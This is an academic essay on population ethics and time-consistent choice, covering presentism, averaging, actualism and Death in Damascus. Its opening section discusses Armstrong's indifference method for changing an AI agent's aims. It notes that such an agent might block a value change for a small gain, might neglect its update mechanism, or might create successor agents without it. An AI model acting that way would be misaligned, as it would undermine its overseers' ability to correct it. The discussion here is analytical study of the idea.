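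In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) develops a method for changing an agent's aims. He first considers agents that are learning which values are correct. Such an agent has no motive to manipulate what it learns only if it can't predict which way its values will move. If it knows how they will change, it should have changed them already. A presentist who knows that Bob will exist fails this condition, because the weight it gives Bob is certain to rise from 0 to 1. Armstrong's second proposal does not require the change to be a form of learning.

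In this proposal, an agent pursues an old aim until a signal tells it to adopt a new one. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. That tiny chance gives the agent a definite expectation of what would have happened without the change. If the change goes through, the agent's score becomes

score = new − E(new | the change happens) + E(old | the change is blocked)

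where "new" and "old" are the values of the history by each aim, and E is an expected value. Looking ahead, the agent expects the first two terms to cancel, so only the old aim affects what it does. After the change, both expectations are fixed numbers, so the agent simply pursues the new aim. Armstrong proves that it gains nothing by either blocking the change or bringing it about.

For the trustee, the old aim is Alice's welfare and the new aim is Alice's and Bob's together.

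| Opening move | If the change happens | If it is blocked | Score expected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | *y*, worth 3 by the new aim | *x*, worth 2 by the old aim | 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 |
| *v* | *y*, worth 4 by the new aim | *x*, worth 1 by the old aim | 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 |

The trustee opens with *u*. After Bob's birth, *y* scores 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 and *x* scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so it chooses *y*. An ordinary presentist takes the same path, but would have given up as much as 1 unit to avoid it. The compensated trustee would give up none of Alice's welfare to avoid it, because fixing the date and going on to *x* would also score 2, as would preventing Bob's birth. Alice actually receives only 1 unit, since the compensation counts only in the trustee's scoring and is not welfare for anyone.

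The savings couple would also stop wasting money on the annuity. With compensation, staying free scores 100 in advance and signing scores 97, so they stay free, and they save after the birth.

### Can compensation rescue person-affecting views?

Presentism, actualism and necessitarianism are known as person-affecting views. The compensated trustee's policy maximises some function of histories, but this is a very weak test of whether indifference methods put such views on a rigorous footing, because one can construct such a function for any definite policy. One could equally construct a function that gives the highest score to the history in which the couple pay the broker twice and end up with their original plan.

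The compensated couple would do just that. Armstrong shows that his agent pursues its current aim as if it would always keep it, so it behaves like a naive chooser. The 2 units the couple pay the broker are a loss by both their rankings, and compensation does not prevent it.

Armstrong acknowledges that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. A compensated presentist would therefore create the sad person to keep 1 unit in the evening and then give up 20 the next morning, just as a naive one would. Compensation has removed the creator's wish to avoid a later loss, which was the only thing that protected the new person.

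In the evening, the compensated chooser is indifferent to making the person happy, even when it could do so without making anyone else worse off. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a change that is better for someone and worse for nobody is an improvement. Compensation cannot fix this, because it does not change the ranking before the birth. Armstrong proves that his agent is indifferent between present acts that affect only the aim it will have later.

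A small incentive can also overcome the trustee's indifference to rewriting. If a contract fixing the date came with a gift of 0.01 units for Alice, the compensated trustee would sign it, even though Bob would lose 2 units. Armstrong mentions the related worries that an agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its aims, or might create other agents that lack it.

Without such a gift, the compensated trustee gains nothing by rewriting its aims, so it will leave them alone if, like the agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*, it changes them only for a strict gain. This is a kind of reflective consistency. But an ordinary presentist choosing before Bob's birth would not become such a trustee, because a compensated successor would give Alice 1 unit and a fixed-date successor would give her 2. Someone else would have to install the compensation, as the designers do in Armstrong's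 case because they want an AI that accepts new values. Anyone who installs it for Bob's sake already gives weight to his welfare before he exists, and could have built a trustee that does the same.

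## Counting everyone who ever lives

A trustee that gives Bob's welfare full weight before he is born has no reason to fear its own choices after his birth. On the total view, it ranks *v* followed by *y* first both before and after Bob arrives. Any other fixed ranking of complete histories would also keep a chooser consistent over time, even one that doesn't add up welfare, as long as the chooser treats chance in the orthodox way.

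### Why the rest of the best plan stays best

Suppose the chooser knows which history each plan leads to. The best plan leads to a history that ranks at least as high as every other history available at the start. As time passes, some histories become unavailable and no new ones become available, so the planned history still ranks at least as high as every alternative that remains.

Chance makes the argument slightly longer. Let V(*h*) be the fixed value of history *h*, and let a plan's value be the average of V over the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that plan *a* is best at the start and has a probability *p*, greater than zero, of reaching some later choice point. Suppose also that, at this point, some other way of continuing would be better than the rest of *a* by an amount *d*. The chooser could then have adopted a different plan at the start, which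 was to follow *a* but switch if it reached that point. The new plan differs from *a* on that branch only, so

value of the new plan = value of *a* + *p* × *d*.

This is more than the value of *a*, which contradicts the assumption that *a* was best. So the rest of a best plan is still best at every point the chooser can reach.

The argument depends on ordinary updating because the chooser works out *d* with the probabilities it has on arrival, and these must match the ones it assigned to that branch in advance. It depends on expected utility because each branch must contribute its own term to the sum, whatever would have happened on the others. A chooser that gives certainty a special value can reverse a plan even if its ranking of histories stays fixed. Suppose it prefers a sure total of 100 to an 80 per cent chance of 140, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of 140 to a 25 per cent chance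 of 100, where the total is otherwise zero. If it has a 25 per cent chance of being offered a choice between the sure total and the gamble, it will plan to gamble, but will take the sure total when the offer comes.

A chooser that meets these conditions makes the same choices whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute, except when options tie. It also has no reason to change its aims, unless the aims themselves affect the world. This doesn't show that its ranking is good, because a chooser that ranked histories by how many people in them were called Bob would be just as consistent.

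Philosophers often describe this kind of evaluation as timeless. Greaves uses the word for states of affairs that cover the whole history of the universe, and Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, uses "timeless population" for everyone who ever lives. The word describes what they evaluate and doesn't commit them to a theory of choice. Someone can rank complete histories and still choose each act only for its effects. Timeless decision theory is a separate claim about how to choose, and a presentist could adopt it too.

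### Totals, averages and a death

If *w*_i is the lifetime welfare of person *i*, the total view is V = Σ *w*_i and the critical-level view is V = Σ (*w*_i − α). The all-time average view divides the total by *N*, the number of people who ever live:

V = (1/*N*) Σ *w*_i.

Simplifying these views by leaving out people who have died brings the reversals back for the average view, even though nobody can do anything more for those people.

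Suppose A is alive now, with a lifetime welfare of 10, and nobody lived before her. D will live after A's death whatever anyone does, with a welfare of 4. A planner can create C, who would live at the same time as D and have a welfare of 6. Creating C would affect neither A nor D.

| Measure | Without C | With C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone from now on, while A is alive | 7 | 6.67 | Without C |
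| Average of the living, after A's death | 4 | 5 | With C |
| All-time average, at either date | 7 | 6.67 | Without C |
| Total of everyone from now on, while A is alive | 14 | 20 | With C |
| Total of the living, after A's death | 4 | 10 | With C |

Adding a person with welfare *w* to *n* others whose average is *m* changes the average by (*w* − *m*)/(*n* + 1). Creating C therefore raises the average only if the others average less than 6. Their average is 7 while A is counted, but it falls to 4 when she dies and is no longer counted. The planner therefore decides against creating C at first, but creates C after A's death.

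Unlike the grandmother in the orchard case, A has no stake in the later choice. Her welfare matters here only as part of the standard C has to meet.

Leaving A out subtracts 10 units from both options' totals and 10 − α from both critical-level sums, so C stays ahead by the same amount. Someone who holds either view can therefore ignore the dead once their lifetime welfare is settled, but someone who averages has to keep counting them to stay consistent.

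### The ancient Egyptians

The all-time average never reverses in this example, but it makes the decision about C depend on people who died long ago. Suppose archaeologists discover that three people lived before A, each with a welfare of 2. The average welfare without C is then 4, and creating C raises it to 4.33, so the planner should create C after all.

This change of plan is consistent, because the planner has learned something. But the discovery seems to have nothing to do with C. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) traces this objection, now known as the Egyptology objection, to Parfit, who used the ancient Egyptians as his example.

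Grill's own remedy is to average within each period and add up the results. He assigns each life to the period, perhaps a year, in which it begins. If *a*_t is the average lifetime welfare of the people born in period *t*, then

V = Σ *a*_t.

If D and C would be born in the same year, this view gives 10 + 4 = 14 without C and 10 + 5 = 15 with C. It therefore recommends creating C both before and after A's death, regardless of what anyone discovers.

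Assigning each life to its year of birth avoids a problem that Grill identifies with counting it in every year it lasts. Suppose two people are born in the same year. One lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other could live for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with a lifetime welfare of 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in every year, and the yearly averages add up to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, which adds up to 5,730. The early death raises the sum by 130, even though it makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

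Counting lives by year of birth avoids that result, but it oddly favours spreading births over different years even when this makes no difference to anyone's life. If C were born in a year with no other births, and an empty year counts as zero, the sum would be 10 + 4 + 6 = 20 instead of 15.

Grill also accepts that a new life's value still depends on how well its contemporaries do. He finds this hard to believe about existing people but easier to accept about future people. A rule that built this difference into its ranking would have to treat each generation differently once it was born and bring back the kind of reversal that presentism produces.

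### Which rankings can ignore the dead?

Economists have turned the objection into an axiom, called independence of the utilities of the dead. If everyone born before some date has already died, and their lives are the same under both options, then how well those lives went should not affect the ranking. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, use this axiom to single out a family of rankings for histories that may differ in population size, birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime welfare. They call the family critical-level generalised utilitarianism, and its members have the form

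V = Σ [*g*(*w*_i) − *g*(α)],

where *g* is an increasing function. If *g* is a straight line, this is the ordinary critical-level view, and the total view is the case where α is zero. If *g* flattens out as welfare rises, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

It is surprising that such a modest axiom about the dead should settle so much about the living. In a later survey, *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson give a short proof for the case in which the same people exist in every history. It combines the axiom with three others:

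- Continuity: small changes in welfare do not make the ranking jump.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which life.
- Strong Pareto: the Pareto principle holds, and two histories are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both.

With at least three people, a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it adds up *g*(*w*_i).

The main step of the argument is to move everyone whom a choice leaves unaffected, whether dead, living or unborn, to a period that ends before anyone affected by the choice is born. By strong Pareto, this makes no difference to the ranking as long as their lifetime welfare stays the same. They are now among the dead, so the axiom makes their level of welfare irrelevant, and it must have been irrelevant before the move as well. Given the other axioms, a ranking that doesn't depend on the welfare levels of unaffected people has to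 be a sum.

The economists Alyssa Rusonik and Itzhak Gilboa give a more direct argument in a 2025 paper also called *Population Ethics*. They assume that a planner can rank all finite populations, and that adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which one ranks higher. The average view breaks the second condition in the example, because D and C together rank above D alone, but not once A joins both groups. Rusonik and Gilboa also assume that enough repetitions of any improvement can outweigh any fixed loss. All three conditions hold exactly when the planner ranks populations by adding up a value for each person's position in life.

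Someone who wants to discount later lives can reject the step in the 1999 proof that changes when people live. If a life counts for less the later it comes, two histories can give everyone the same lifetime welfare and still differ in value. Broome considers a similar argument against discounting, about an embryo that could be frozen and born later. He does not think it very powerful, because people inclined to discount will make an exception to the Pareto principle.

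A decision rule can consistently discount later lives if it measures the discount from a fixed date. But at 1 per cent a year, a person born 500 years ago would then count about 145 times as much as one born today, which Broome doubts anyone would accept. Those who favour discounting want to measure it from the present, which keeps changing. A government could then rightly choose a policy in 2020 while knowing that in 2023 it would rightly judge the policy a mistake.

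Like the average, rank-discounted utilitarianism can reverse its ranking of two plans when the planner stops counting someone who has died. This view orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and A now has a welfare of 5. One plan gives B 4 and C 10, and another gives B 5 and C 7. With A included, the first plan scores 4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 9 and the second scores 5 + 2.5 + 1.75 = 9.25. If the planner drops A when she dies, the scores become 9 and 8.5, so the first plan ranks higher.

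Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, reject the view partly because it leads to time inconsistency, since a generation's weight depends on its rank in history. This objection is fair against a planner who recalculates the ranks without the dead. A planner who kept A in the ranking forever would have fixed ranks and never reverse a decision, but would face the Egyptology objection.

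### Consistency in decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar destination by asking what a rule must look like if it is to guide choices at every point of every decision tree. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, applies this approach to trees in which the population itself depends on what people choose. He derives classical utilitarianism from consistent choice in such trees, a form of ethical liberalism, the irrelevance of distant ancestors and a weak continuity condition. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, builds up a related argument from four conditions on choice:

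- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite decision tree.
- Consistency: it recommends the same moves at a choice point whether one treats that point as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, the rule accepts the same results in both, however the choices are arranged.
- Continuity: moves that stay acceptable as the probabilities approach some limit are acceptable at the limit too.

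The first three conditions imply that the rule follows a single complete ranking that handles chance branch by branch, as the earlier proof requires. Adding continuity implies that the rule maximises expected utility. Hammond also gives the converse, that anyone who always maximises such a ranking satisfies the first three conditions.

To get from there to a sum of welfare, he adds two ethical assumptions. The first is that only each person's own prospects matter, not whether people do well or badly together. On this assumption, a coin flip that gives two people either 10 each or nothing each is exactly as good as one that decides which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Someone who cares about equality in the outcome will disagree. The second assumption is that when a choice affects only one person, society should do what is right for that person.

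Hammond treats non-existence as a characteristic that a potential person might have. If someone will never exist whatever anyone does, any decision is acceptable on their behalf, so their welfare must be a constant. He sets that constant at zero, which leaves the sum of the welfare of everyone who comes into existence.

Presentism has to break one of these conditions, and it is not obvious which. Hammond calls consistency almost tautological, because someone who has reached a choice point faces only the rest of the tree. The savings couple can meet this condition, because their rule recommends saving after the birth, whichever tree the choice belongs to. But they break consequentialism, because they spend if they have to decide before the birth and save if they decide afterwards, although the same two histories are available each time.

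A presentist can answer that the date of a choice matters because it determines who exists to be counted. Hammond allows the description of a consequence to include anything ethically relevant. If it includes the date of the choice, the couple's two trees no longer offer the same consequences, and the axiom no longer excludes presentism. His theorem therefore counts against presentism only for people who already think that the timing of a choice makes no ethical difference by itself.

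The sum must also be finite. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, assume that the expected number of people who ever live is finite and that individual welfare has upper and lower limits. They rank policies by the expected total welfare of everyone who ever exists, so each generation counts in proportion to its chance of existing. If every generation faces a 1 per cent risk of being the last, the hundredth generation after the present one gets a weight of about 0.37. These weights resemble discount factors but do not cause reversals. If humanity survives for 50 generations, updating multiplies the weights of all later generations by the same factor, so their relative priority does not change.

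### Replacement and the Repugnant Conclusion

Wei Dai's rule U favoured replacing two people with four who are easier to satisfy, by 180 to 100. A critical level α can block this replacement. Because replacement adds four lives, its lead falls to 80 − 4α, and it loses if α is above 20. But if α were 30, nine newcomers with 40 each would be enough for replacement to win again. By the all-time average, the original trade is worse because it lowers the average from 50 to 30, but it would be better if the four newcomers had 80 each.

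The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For any population, however large and well off, the total view ranks higher some much larger population in which everyone has a life barely worth living. This follows almost immediately in Rusonik and Gilboa's framework if adding one barely good life is an improvement, because their third condition implies that enough such lives outweigh anything. They regard that condition as the key one for judging where utilitarian reasoning applies, and they do not present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

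Nakano and Nishimura's model shows the pressure towards larger populations in a single plan. A planner divides resources among generations and decides how many generations there will be. In one case, the planner has 150 units of resources, which do not grow, and a generation that consumes *c* has a welfare of ln *c* + α. The critical-level sum is highest when 55 generations consume about 2.73 units each. If α is 2, each has a welfare of about 3, while the total view would divide the same 150 units among 408 generations, each with a welfare of about 1.

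Both plans are consistent. After ten generations, a critical-level planner who recalculated from the remaining stock would still want exactly 45 more.

A critical level keeps barely good lives from adding up to something better, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level α is 5, adding ten people with a welfare of 1 changes the sum by −40, while adding one person with a welfare of −10 changes it by −15. The view therefore ranks creating the one miserable person above creating the ten whose lives are worth living. Greaves describes a dilemma in setting the level. If it is low, huge populations with welfare just above it still rank above small flourishing ones. Raising it enough to make that ranking acceptable makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

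Hammond offers two responses. His 1992 paper sets the zero point of welfare at the level where it is ethically appropriate for a person to come into existence, and he allows this to be well above the level at which the person would be glad to be alive. In practice this is a critical level, and the dilemma applies to it as well. His preferred answer in 1988 was that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families. Those interests can outweigh the value of extra children, but they give no reason to prefer the smaller population when the parents would be equally happy either way.

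Judging each period by itself instead of ranking whole histories does not help. *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) shows that, even in a framework that permits discounting, period-by-period evaluations can agree with a timeless ranking only if the underlying principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Giving up neutrality

On the total view, creating C makes the outcome better by 6 units, even if it affects no one else. On a critical-level view, adding a person is neutral only if their welfare is exactly α, but most people drawn to neutrality want it to cover a wide range of ordinary lives.

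Broome considers keeping such a range by treating the larger and smaller populations as not comparable. He then shows that this kind of neutrality covers more than it should. Suppose four people have a welfare of 4 each, and that adding a fifth at either 1 or 3 falls within the neutral range. Compare three histories:

| History | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|
| Nobody added | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Fifth person added at 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 |
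| Fifth person added at 3, and the fourth loses 1 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 |

The last history is better than the middle one because the same people have more welfare in total, and it is shared more equally. If adding nobody were better than the last history, it would also be better than the middle one, which would contradict neutrality. So the last history is not worse than adding nobody, even though the fourth person is worse off and the only other change, the added life, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because the added life cancels out a harm to someone else.

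Governments value the lives that a safety measure saves but ignore the children whom the survivors will go on to have. He concludes that governments cannot justify this by appealing to neutrality if an apparently neutral change in population can cancel out other benefits and harms. On the total view, they would have to count those children from the start.

### Counting beings who might have existed

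In response to Wei Dai's problem, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a still wider count that includes the preferences of possible beings as well as actual ones. This would remove the inconsistency, because a birth adds nobody to the list of possible beings.

The reply was that if every possible preference has equal weight, the preferences cancel out. For every possible being that wants a forest preserved, another wants it cut down just as strongly. The same is true of any other pair of histories, so the chooser is indifferent between all of them. This indifference is consistent, but it gives no guidance about what to choose.

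The cancellation depends on counting what a being wants even in histories where it never exists. Hammond's potential people do not cancel, because each contributes zero unless they come into existence. Hanson's proposal could also avoid the cancellation by giving possible beings unequal weights, but then someone has to justify the weights. One natural choice is to weight each being's satisfaction by the probability that it will exist under the plan in question. This gives the expected total satisfaction of everyone who ever lives, which is Wei Dai's rule U again.

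## Choices that change their own verdict

Actualism avoids presentism's reversals when everyone knows who will be born. An actualist trustee who knows that Bob will exist counts him from the start, and so ranks *v* followed by *y* first both before and after his birth. But actualism has a problem when the choice itself determines who will exist. The choice then settles who is actual, and therefore the standard by which an actualist judges it, even if no time passes.

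### How actualism scores an option

Suppose the chooser in fact takes option *c*. Judged from *c*, the value of any option *a* is

V_c(*a*) = Σ u_i(*a*), summed over every being *i* that ever exists if the chooser takes *c*.

An option is right if no alternative has a higher value by the same standard.

Someone who exists under *c* may not exist under *a*, so the rule needs a value for u_i(*a*) in that case. The simplest choice is zero. The total version of actualism in Gustafsson (2024), *The Need for Merely Possible People*, has the same effect as choosing zero, because it adds up the welfare only of actual people who also exist in the history being assessed. With a value of zero, a happy life counts as better for the person than never existing, and a miserable life counts as worse.

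Philosophers dispute that comparison, because if a history without a certain miserable man had come about, there would have been no such man for it to be better for. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, accepts that such a history is better for the man than the real one, but denies that it would still have been better for him if it had come about. He points out that a living person can prefer a history in which they were never born, even though they would have no preferences in that history. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, mentions Jeff McMahan's account, which avoids the comparison. On that account, a life is not worth living if its evils outweigh its goods, and "better never to have existed" is only a metaphor.

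Averaging gives odd results. Suppose two parents have a welfare of 50 each, whether or not they have a daughter with a welfare of 20. If they have her, all three are actual and the average is 40. In the history without her, Gustafsson's average version counts only the parents, so the average is 50. On this version, having her was therefore wrong, although her life is good and her parents lost nothing. Adding up welfare avoids this result.

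### Joy, Alice and Bob

A couple can create Joy, who would have a welfare of 50, or create no one. The choice affects nobody else.

| What the couple do | Who counts | Value of creating Joy | Value of creating no one | What was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create Joy | Joy | 50 | 0 | Creating Joy |
| Create no one | Nobody affected | 0 | 0 | Either |

Creating no one is right if the couple does it, but wrong if they create Joy instead. Spencer calls such an option attractively permissible. The couple can never violate a duty to create Joy, because they have the duty only if they fulfil it. This is actualism's explanation of why nobody does wrong by not creating a happy child.

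It has more trouble when the child would be miserable. Suppose Joy's welfare would be −50. If the couple create her, they act wrongly. If they refrain, both options are worth zero, so creating her counts as permissible. Spencer calls this an elusive permission, since the couple would lose it by using it. Most people think creating Joy would be wrong whether or not the couple did it.

Earl reads actualism differently, treating people whose existence depends on a choice as merely possible at least until someone has caused them to exist. The verdict then no longer depends on what the couple will do, but before they act, they have no reason to avoid creating the child for her own sake.

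In the next case the couple have to create either Alice or Bob, and either child would have a welfare of −50.

| What the couple do | Who counts | Value of creating Alice | Value of creating Bob | What was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create Alice | Alice | −50 | 0 | Creating Bob |
| Create Bob | Bob | 0 | −50 | Creating Alice |

Whichever child they create, creating the other would have been right. Gustafsson calls this a variance dilemma, in which at least one option is not wrong, but each would be wrong if the couple chose it. The result is even stranger when the lives are unequal. If Bob's welfare would be −80 and the couple create Alice, actualism implies that they ought to have created Bob. Spencer is not sure what the right answer is in such a case, but he is sure that actualism's answer is wrong.

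A variance dilemma can arise with only one miserable child. Suppose a woman can create a child with a welfare of −50 and would be 1 unit better off for it. Under actualism, if she refrains, only her welfare counts, so creating the child would have been better by 1 unit. If she creates the child, the child's welfare counts too, so refraining would have been better by 49 units. Most people would find this choice easy, but under actualism she acts wrongly either way.

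Now suppose that Alice and Bob would each have a welfare of 50.

| What the couple do | Who counts | Value of creating Alice | Value of creating Bob | What was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create Alice | Alice | 50 | 0 | Creating Alice |
| Create Bob | Bob | 0 | 50 | Creating Bob |

Here each option is attractively permissible, and whichever one the couple choose becomes their duty. That remains true if Alice would have 90 and Bob only 10. Many philosophers hold that the couple ought to create the happier child. Spencer doubts this, and thinks it is one of the claims we must give up if we accept that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for an actual person.

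### Strong and weak actualism

Caspar Hare's *Voices from Another World* (2007) distinguishes two easily confused rules. Strong actualism, the rule in the tables above, judges every option by the people who are in fact actual. Weak actualism judges each option by the people who would be actual if the chooser took it. In symbols, weak actualism permits *a* if V_a(*a*) is at least as high as V_a(*b*) for every alternative *b*.

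| Choice | Right by strong actualism | Right by weak actualism |
|---|---|---|
| Happy child or no one | Creating the child always; creating no one only if the couple do so | Both |
| Miserable child or no one | Creating no one always; creating the child only if the couple don't | Creating no one |
| Miserable Alice or miserable Bob | The one they don't create | Neither |
| Happy Alice or happy Bob | The one they create | Both |

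The two rules always agree about the act someone performs, because the people who would exist if the chooser performed it are the people who do exist. They disagree only about acts the chooser doesn't perform. This difference lets weak actualism condemn creating a miserable child even when nobody creates one, and its verdicts never depend on which act the chooser performs.

The third row shows the problem. If creating Alice and creating Bob are both wrong, and the couple have to do one or the other, then they ought to create Bob to avoid creating Alice, and they ought to create Alice to avoid creating Bob. Gustafsson says that weak actualism violates compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Spencer is less troubled by both acts being wrong. When a mother is forced to decide which of her two children will suffer, her decision is at least good for the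 other child, whereas the couple's act is terrible for the only person it affects, whichever child they create.

*The Parent Trap* (2025), which argues that theories of this kind can require people to make themselves worse off by having a child, also argues that Hare's labels are misleading. Weak actualism is not actualist, because its verdict on an act can depend on someone who never exists. The paper calls it "conditional maximization" and keeps the name "moral actualism" for the strong form. This seems fair, because people usually accept actualism on the grounds that merely possible people don't matter, and weak actualism lets a merely possible child's misery make an act wrong.

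The word "actual" can also mislead. Gustafsson describes a "super-strong" reading on which it always refers to the one history that really happens, even at choice points that nobody reaches. Someone at such a point would have to act for the people of a different history and could ignore everyone around them. He asks how a chooser there could know that they were not in the actual world.

Hare is not an actualist. In a summary of the paper on his academic home page, he holds that how someone else would have fared in your place can sometimes matter, even if that person never exists. Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, credits Hare with refuting both forms of actualism and offers a further case against them, called Addition Plus. In Spencer's figures for the case, one option creates only A, with a welfare of 10. Another creates A with 11 and B with 1, and the last creates both with 5 each. If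 it is wrong to leave B with 1 when an equal division was available, then creating A alone seems a reasonable way to avoid that wrong. But creating A alone is wrong on both forms of actualism, since A is then the only person who exists and could have had 11. The best justification for it is that B would have fared badly under the alternative, but B never exists. Spencer replies that the case depends partly on equality, which he leaves aside.

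### Can what one ought to do depend on what one does?

A rule has normative variance when whether an act is right depends on whether the chooser performs it. Let C(*a*) be the set of options that are permissible if the chooser takes *a*. A choice involves normative variance when C(*a*) differs from C(*b*) for some pair of options *a* and *b*. Erik Carlson, who credits the idea and the name to Wlodek Rabinowicz, objects to normative variance, as did H. A. Prichard. Broome thinks it is implausible enough to cast severe doubt on actualism.

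This can also happen when no one is created. Suppose someone can adopt one of two children and would do slightly more good by adopting the second. Spencer suggests that if parents may give their own child a smaller benefit rather than give a stranger's child a larger one, then adopting the first child is permissible only if the person actually adopts that child.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that this dependence is not paradoxical in itself. According to Spencer, he objects to a theory that makes wrongdoing unavoidable. The couple who must create miserable Alice or miserable Bob always have a right act available, but whichever child they create, they would violate the theory.

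Bykvist also discusses a difficulty about deliberation that Carlson raised earlier. To find out whether an act is right, the couple would have to know whether they are going to perform it. If they already believe that they will, or that they won't, they have nothing left to deliberate about.

Spencer answers that the couple don't need the full verdict. They can ask of each option whether it would be right if they took it, and rule out any that would not be. With Joy, this test rules out neither option, so they have to pick one arbitrarily. The test also works for happy Alice and Bob, but not for the two miserable children, because it rules out both options. Spencer's own view, stable actualism, gives up the strong actualist verdict in that case. The objection about deliberation is therefore serious in exactly the cases where Bykvist's complaint about unavoidable wrongdoing already applies.

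### Right in fact and right to choose

Daniel Cohen accepts strong actualism's verdicts but denies that the couple should base their choice directly on them. In 2019 he distinguished what is objectively permissible from what is subjectively permissible, meaning permissible given what the chooser knows. Until the couple choose, they don't know which history is actual, so they don't know which standard applies. Cohen says that, for each act, they should estimate how far short of the best available result they would expect actual people to fall if they performed it.

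Creating a child with a welfare of −50 leaves an actual person 50 units worse off than she could have been, while creating no one leaves nobody worse off, so the couple should create no one. Neither creating happy Joy nor leaving her uncreated produces a shortfall, so they may do either. If they must choose between Alice at −50 and Bob at −80, the shortfalls are 50 and 80, so they should create Alice. If both children would have a welfare of −50, the couple may create either one.

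This gives sensible guidance in every case that was a problem for strong actualism, including the woman who would gain 1 unit from having a miserable child. It is also compatible with the thought, common among parents, that it would in some sense have been wrong not to have the child they now have. Its weak point is a choice between a happy child and a much happier one. Neither act leaves a shortfall, so both are subjectively permissible. Cohen admits this is counterintuitive but thinks such cases are unusual.

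Cohen also relies on a peculiar kind of ignorance, since the couple may know everything about the lives Alice and Bob would lead and be unsure only of their own decision. Once they have created Alice, they are no longer unsure of that either. Strong actualism then implies that they acted wrongly, while Cohen's theory implies only that they chose sensibly beforehand.

### Death in Damascus

Decision theory has a well-known problem with nearly the same structure, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death will go to the city written in his appointment book, which is based on a prediction of where the man will be. Suppose the prediction is right nine times out of ten, whichever city the man chooses.

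| What the man decides | Chance that Aleppo is safe | Chance that Damascus is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ride to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Choosing either city is evidence that the other would have been better. The pattern is that of miserable Alice and miserable Bob, and it also disturbs the man while he is still making up his mind. If *p* is his confidence that he will go to Aleppo, the chance that Death will be there is

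0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.8 this is 0.74, so Damascus looks much safer. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, *p* falls, and once it drops below one half, Aleppo looks safer again.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. An act is ratifiable if it looks best supposing the chooser has finally decided on it. Neither of the man's acts passes. Weak actualists apply the same kind of test to morality, since they judge each act supposing the chooser takes it. Spencer notes that Bykvist had called weak actualism "ratificationism".

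The other cases have parallels too. If a benefactor leaves a prize in whichever city he predicts the man will be in, both acts are ratifiable, just as creating happy Alice and creating happy Bob are each right if done. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. While he is confident that he won't press it, he is also confident that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing looks best. But if he decided to press it, pressing would look disastrous. Similarly, when a woman would gain 1 unit from having a miserable child, creating the child looks good to a strong actualist only as long as she doesn't do it.

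Several decision theorists, including Egan and Harper, have answered such problems with a stability condition: having the highest expected value makes an act rational only if the act would still have the highest expected value given that the agent chooses it. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2016), Hare and Brian Hedden argue against a wider family of theories, namely all those on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do.

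### Evidence that shifts and standards that shift

The man in Damascus does not know which city the book names. Death will be in that city whatever the man does, so someone who had read the book would know which city was safe. The man's decision changes his evidence about where Death will be, but his aim remains to survive.

The couple choosing between two miserable children are not missing any such fact. A friend who knew exactly what they were about to do could tell them only that, by strong actualism, it was wrong and the alternative was right. If they switched, the friend would have to say the same about their new choice. Their act creates a person and makes that person's welfare the standard, rather than giving them evidence about a standard that was already in place.

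Tossing a coin can help the man but not the couple. If Death cannot foresee how the coin will land and is equally likely to be in either city, the man can toss it and survive half the time. Tossing is also ratifiable, because supposing he tosses, no other option looks better. If the couple toss a coin and it leads them to create Alice, she exists with a welfare of −50, and creating Bob outright would have been better for her than leaving it to chance.

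So a test that makes sense for the man needs a separate defence when philosophers apply it to creation. He has a reason to care whether an act still looks good once he has decided on it, because his decision is evidence about where Death will be. The couple's decision gives them no new evidence about how good either child's life would be. If happy Alice would have 90 and happy Bob 10, creating Bob passes weak actualism's test, but only because Alice would then never exist, so her 90 would not count.

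## Requiring that a choice be endorsed after it is made

Spencer proposes that an option, such as creating a child, is permissible only if it would still be permissible once the chooser had taken it. He reasons that if a couple may create a child only on condition that they don't, they have a permission they can never use.

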